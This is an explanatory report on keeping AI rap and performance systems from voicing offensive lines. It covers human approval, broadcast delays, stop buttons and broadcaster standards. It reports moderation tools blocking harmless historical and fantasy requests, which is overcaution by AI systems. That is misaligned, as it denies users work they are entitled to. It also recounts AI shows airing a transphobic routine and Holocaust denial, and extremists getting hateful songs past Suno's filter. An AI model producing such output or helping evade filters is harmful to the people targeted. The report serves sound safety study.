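Ramesh and colleagues tried to correct the errors by having a language model choose the best replacement from a set of similar words. In "I love to eat crap and lobster for dinner", the candidates would include "crab" and "craft", and the word "lobster" suggests "crab". The best model corrected 25% of the Amazon errors and 28% of the YouTube errors they tested. Its first choice was still a taboo word in about 15% to 17% of cases. Another model chose "porn" over "corn" to complete "I love". The researchers suspect that such models learn mostly from text for adults.

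These false alarms are acceptable for the robot's own lines. If the approved lyrics contain "crab" and the recogniser outputs "crap", the program can't determine whether the error came from the voice or the recogniser, but it can replace the line either way.

The human rapper's lines are harder to handle because the robot's prompt is a transcript of them. If the recogniser adds an insult, the robot may respond to something the rapper never said. The program can't ask the rapper to perform the verse again, but it could leave any doubtful swear word out of the prompt. The reply might then miss a real insult, which is usually a smaller problem than responding to an invented one.

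## Human control and platform rules in live shows and song services

The people running a live show can catch some of what an automatic filter misses. An operator can approve each line before the robot raps it, delay the broadcast by a few seconds, cut the sound, or switch to material checked beforehand. Each of these measures makes the show a little less spontaneous. They also depend on somebody paying attention, which did not happen in several broadcasts.

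### Approving lines before the audience hears them

Theatre groups have improvised with language models since at least 2017, usually with people between the model and the audience. *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2017) describes 30 shows in which an AI performer improvised with human actors, before almost 3,000 spectators in total. *Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) describes a later format in which human actors spoke the machine's lines. A program sent lines to some actors through headphones, people supplied lines for others, and the audience and cast had to guess who was speaking for the machine. An actor in such a show hears an offensive line before the audience does and could refuse to say it, but each refusal slightly spoils the game, which only works if actors say what they hear.

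Other groups give the performers more freedom. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (2021), an operator runs the AI narrator and human actors turn its story into scenes. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy with language models, describes a troupe that took ideas for climate-themed scenes from AI. Performers who only borrow ideas can drop a bad one without anybody noticing, but according to the review, audiences then mainly judge the human performers. That would suit a comedy club better than a robot rap battle, where people come to hear the robot.

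Rap also leaves an operator less time than theatre does. An operator who reads four words a second would need 16 seconds to read a 64-word reply, which would stretch Shimon's pause from 11.7 seconds to about 28. Approving one line at a time is quicker and lets the operator read the next line while the robot raps the current one. An eight-word line takes two seconds to read and perhaps half a second to approve. The operator can therefore keep up at 80 beats per minute, when a one-bar line lasts three seconds, but falls a second further behind with every line at 160, when it lasts 1.5 seconds.

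The operator's extra check could be worth the delay. In the earlier example of regeneration, an eight-line verse still had a 40% chance of containing an offensive line after filtering. If the operator catches nine in ten of those lines, the chance drops to about 5%. An operator who has just approved 200 harmless lines in a row would probably catch fewer.

Operators should reject lines and let the program write the replacements. In *Improbotics*, the human-written lines were shorter than the machine's and had more spelling and grammar mistakes, perhaps because people typed them under time pressure. A speech synthesiser would read the misspellings aloud. Mathewson and Mirowski found that rehearsal gave performers more control over events, so an operator should practise with the system before the show.

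### Delays and stop buttons

A broadcast delay holds back the sound for a few seconds so that an operator can cut it. The length needed depends on how much the operator wants to remove. If the operator takes two seconds to recognise a slur and press the button, a two-second delay is just enough to bleep it. Removing a whole three-second line requires a delay of up to five seconds, since the slur may be the last word. Removing a verse of eight such lines could require a delay of 26 seconds.

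The delay protects only people watching from elsewhere, because the crowd in the hall hears the loudspeakers directly. It also slows the conversation on an interactive stream. If the stream runs 26 seconds late, a viewer who types a joking insult waits at least that long for the reply.

A stop button cuts the sound immediately for the whole audience and doesn't affect the show until someone presses it. But the operator can't press it until the offensive word is already out. At eight words to a bar and with one second to react, the robot gets through another three to five words before the sound stops, and the video will still include everything up to that point.

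Showing the operator each line a few seconds early combines the two methods. The program can wait for the operator to approve each line, but then a distracted operator causes an awkward pause. Continuing unless someone objects makes the show flow better, but lets everything through if the operator is distracted. Requiring approval is safer for a school, while a late-night venue might accept the risk of continuing without it.

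Human broadcasters also air offensive language by mistake. In March 2026 the British community station Drystone Radio had technical trouble at the start of a live rugby programme. The presenter, who believed he was off air, made several phone calls to fix it, and listeners heard five uses of "fuck" and its variations. The regulator Ofcom found the station in breach of its code, according to RadioToday's *Breach for Drystone Radio over offensive language* (2026). A broadcast delay would have helped only if somebody had been listening to the broadcast and knew it was live.

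### How "Nothing, Forever" lost its channel

"Nothing, Forever", an AI-written parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming on Twitch in December 2022. It ran day and night, and each episode included a stand-up routine by the character Larry Feinberg. On 5 February 2023 the character said he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender is a mental illness, then said that nobody was laughing. Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* reported that Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days and that the makers appealed. None of the words in the routine would be on an ordinary list of swear words and slurs.

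The show normally used Davinci, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. When Davinci started failing that Sunday, the makers avoided downtime by switching to Curie, which they called a less sophisticated predecessor. Curie generated the offensive routine. In their first explanation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the makers said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie.

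The show's makers corrected this the next day, saying they had "mistakenly" believed that the show was using OpenAI's moderation system when nobody had ever put it in place, according to Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*. Davinci's lines had therefore also gone out unchecked for more than seven weeks, and because they were mostly inoffensive, the makers had assumed that a filter was working.

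A long run without offensive lyrics is weak evidence that a filter works, because a model that rarely produces them could have the same run with no filter. The makers could have checked the filter in a minute by giving the system a line it was supposed to block. Anyone running a show should do this before each performance and after any change of model. Testing the fallback is especially important because a team switches to it in a hurry, when something else has already gone wrong.

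The length of the show mattered too. If a model writes one offensive line in 100,000 and the characters speak a line every five seconds, a one-hour performance has 720 lines and less than a 1% chance of an incident. A continuous stream has about 17,000 lines a day and would average one incident roughly every six days.

The show returned on 8 March 2023 with a newer model (GPT-3.5), working content moderation and an "audit view", presumably a screen where staff could review the dialogue. The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023) reports that, according to the makers, nothing had been flagged since the change, a period of only three days.

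Watching such a show in full would take more than four people, each working 40 hours a week. "There's no true keeping up with it," co-creator Skyler Hartle told 404 Media in *‘This…Is Horrible’*. That October, the stream got stuck for about four days on two characters standing silently in front of a refrigerator, which someone watching with a stop button would have noticed within minutes.

The audience shrank from about 10,000 viewers at a time before the suspension to between 1,000 and 1,500 just after the return, and between 30 and 70 later in the year. The makers had replaced the whole cast, which is what many fans complained about, and the novelty had worn off, so the decline does not show that stricter moderation made the show dull.

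### A singing streamer and its filter

Neuro-sama is an animated character that talks and sings on Twitch, using a language model for its conversation. In January 2023, Twitch banned the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct" without specifying the offence. Viewers widely blamed several of the character's remarks, including one that denied the Holocaust two weeks before the ban. The creator, a British programmer known as Vedal, thought these remarks came from the model's attempts at witty replies to viewers.

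Before the ban, Vedal had said that he was improving the output filter, choosing the training data by hand and moderating viewers' comments, which become the model's prompt. These are three of the five places where a filter can act. Another AI parody, of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, let viewers suggest topics without restriction, and platforms banned it several times.

When Neuro-sama's filter blocks a reply, the audience gets the word "filtered" instead. This replacement takes no time to generate, but like a bleep, it reveals that the model had generated something forbidden. In a rap, it would also break the rhyme.

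Neuro-sama's original songs carry less risk than the talk because people write and produce them and can check the lyrics before a performance. A concert is due in Los Angeles on 19 December 2026, and if the songs are fixed in advance, the filter will matter mostly for the talk between them. Shimon's makers could also check the lyrics on their album in advance.

### How broadcasters judge offensive language

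Venues have to decide what an operator should stop, and broadcasting regulators have studied this for years. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) draws on a survey of 4,289 British adults, 24 focus groups and ten long interviews. At least 1,000 people rated each of 183 words and phrases for use on television before and after the 9pm watershed. British broadcasters generally shouldn't show material unsuitable for children before that time.

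Participants consistently objected less to swearing than to discriminatory language, because swearing doesn't target a group. They found swearing more acceptable after 9pm, but considered some racial terms harmful at any hour. A robot's operator could therefore use one blocklist for afternoon shows and another for late shows, with slurs on both and most swear words only on the afternoon list. Ofcom now publishes a guide with separate ratings for before and after the 9pm watershed, which would be a better starting point than a programmer's guess.

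The ratings can't settle every case, since participants said that words alone rarely decide whether something is acceptable. They also considered what a programme broadcast, how, who was speaking and why. "How" includes the channel, the hour and whether the audience had a choice. People accepted more on video-on-demand, where they pick what to watch, so ticket-holders at a late-night rap battle would probably accept more than families crossing a public square. "Why" is hard to apply to a robot, which has no reason of its own for using a word, so the audience will probably ask the people who built it.

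RadioToday's *Sabras Radio found in breach over offensive lyrics* (2026) reports that the station broke Ofcom's rules by playing a song with 18 uses of "motherfucker" in Punjabi and English on a Saturday afternoon in April 2026. The station argued that few children were listening, but Ofcom's guidance treats weekends from 6am to 7pm as hours when children are particularly likely to listen. The presenter had thought he was playing a radio edit, and the station temporarily banned presenters from using their own music storage devices afterwards. A robot's operator could make the same mistake by loading the wrong file of approved lines.

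Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) found that people were more relaxed about swearing if it was accidental and swiftly followed by an apology, but wanted a much stronger justification for discriminatory language. A venue should therefore have a host ready to apologise, but shouldn't expect an apology to excuse a slur.

Standards also change over time, so an operator should revise the list every few years. British participants in 2026 felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing. In New Zealand, *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026), a survey by the broadcasting regulator (BSA), found that tolerance of strong language had fallen since 2021, partly reversing a long rise. Racial slurs were again the least acceptable. The survey tested 31 words in 12 settings, including a hip-hop, rap or other music video on television,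 which is closer to a robot's act than a news programme is but lacks the live audience.

### Song services and the words users supply

A song service has no operator listening to each song. Users can also supply the lyrics themselves, so the company has to control what people ask for as well as what its model writes. Suno's guidelines of August 2026 set a minimum age of 13 and prohibit, among other things, hate speech, credible threats, graphic violence, sexually explicit content and the promotion of suicide or self-harm. The guidelines don't guarantee that every song will suit a small child, so a primary school couldn't rely on them.

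If a song breaks the rules, Suno may remove it, warn the user, or suspend or permanently ban the account. Users can appeal. Listeners can use a button to report a song, though under the guidelines a song that someone finds disagreeable may not break any rule.

Some of Suno's checks have little to do with offence. Its help page says that a song may also fail to generate if it includes the names of well-known artists or copyrighted or trademarked terms. This could cause problems for rap, where boasts often mention brands and rival performers. Suno also doesn't define "excessive profanity", so users can't tell in advance how much swearing will stop a song.

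Stability AI's music generator, Stable Audio, also checks requests before generating anything. According to the company's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?*, it usually blocks a request because the user named a real person, even if only as inspiration. The company wants to prevent imitation of people's voices and styles, and it advises users to describe the sound they want instead. Checking the request is quick, but it can't catch an offensive line that a model adds. When the user supplies every word, the check covers all the lyrics and misses only singing errors and sound-alike words.

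These checks also block harmless work. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the published rules of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users said the tools generally stopped obviously malicious material but also blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. The same request could pass once and fail the next time. Few companies explained how to report a problem or appeal, and appeals could be very slow. People are more likely to post about a blocked request than about one that worked, so the posts don't measure how common false alarms are.

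The researchers recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible. That could work on a song service, where a user can rewrite a flagged line before anyone else hears it. On stage, a warning helps only if an operator has time to act on it, and an appeal is useless once the show has ended.

### The dispute over hateful songs

In June 2024 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that extremists were using Suno to make hateful songs. *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes songs that spread antisemitic and racist stereotypes, and one that praised a mass murderer. People were sharing them on forums and messaging channels popular with extremists. The ADL acknowledged that Suno refused openly violent or hateful requests, but found that its safeguards missed others. Neither Suno nor its partner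 Microsoft replied to the ADL.

Jonathan Pieslak, a professor at the City College of New York who studies extremist culture, thought the report exaggerated the danger. In *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*, he calls Suno "fairly adept at regulating violent and hateful song lyrics". He also found very little interest in such songs. One that praised Hitler had 158 plays on Suno. On a white-nationalist forum, he found two discussions of AI-made music, one with two users and the other with three. He expects organised extremist groups to avoid AI-made music because their followers would see it as inauthentic.

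The two accounts are compatible. A service that blocked 95% of 1,000 hateful requests would have a fairly good filter, but it would still produce 50 songs, more than enough for a report to document. The ADL calls its collection "vast" without giving a number, and Pieslak didn't measure how many requests Suno blocks, so neither establishes how often the filter fails. The play counts are also incomplete, because Suno can't count people who hear a copy on another website.

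An offensive song does less harm when few people hear it, but it is also harder to detect. Suno relies partly on listeners to report songs, and people in a hateful chat group are unlikely to report songs they enjoy. New songs are at first reachable only by link, so a song shared only in such a group may never reach anyone who would object.

Suno's rules have become more specific since the ADL report. The terms the ADL quoted in 2024 banned anything "vulgar", "hateful" or "otherwise objectionable", along with about 15 other broad descriptions. The ADL asked for clearer rules on hate, extremism and violence, and the 2026 guidelines list hate speech, terrorism and credible threats separately. They also set out penalties and an appeal process. The terms of service still apply, so the company may have kept its wider powers.

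Clearer rules aren't evidence that the filter catches more. Testing that would require somebody to submit the same set of hateful and harmless requests every few months and publish the share of each that Suno blocked. The ADL also suggested making users' prompts public, to help people understand coded lyrics, and Gao and colleagues want companies to publish their lists of banned terms. Both would make moderation easier to check, but people could also use a published list to see which words to avoid. A venue can share its list with the performers and keep it from the audience, but a service open to everybody can't separate the two groups.
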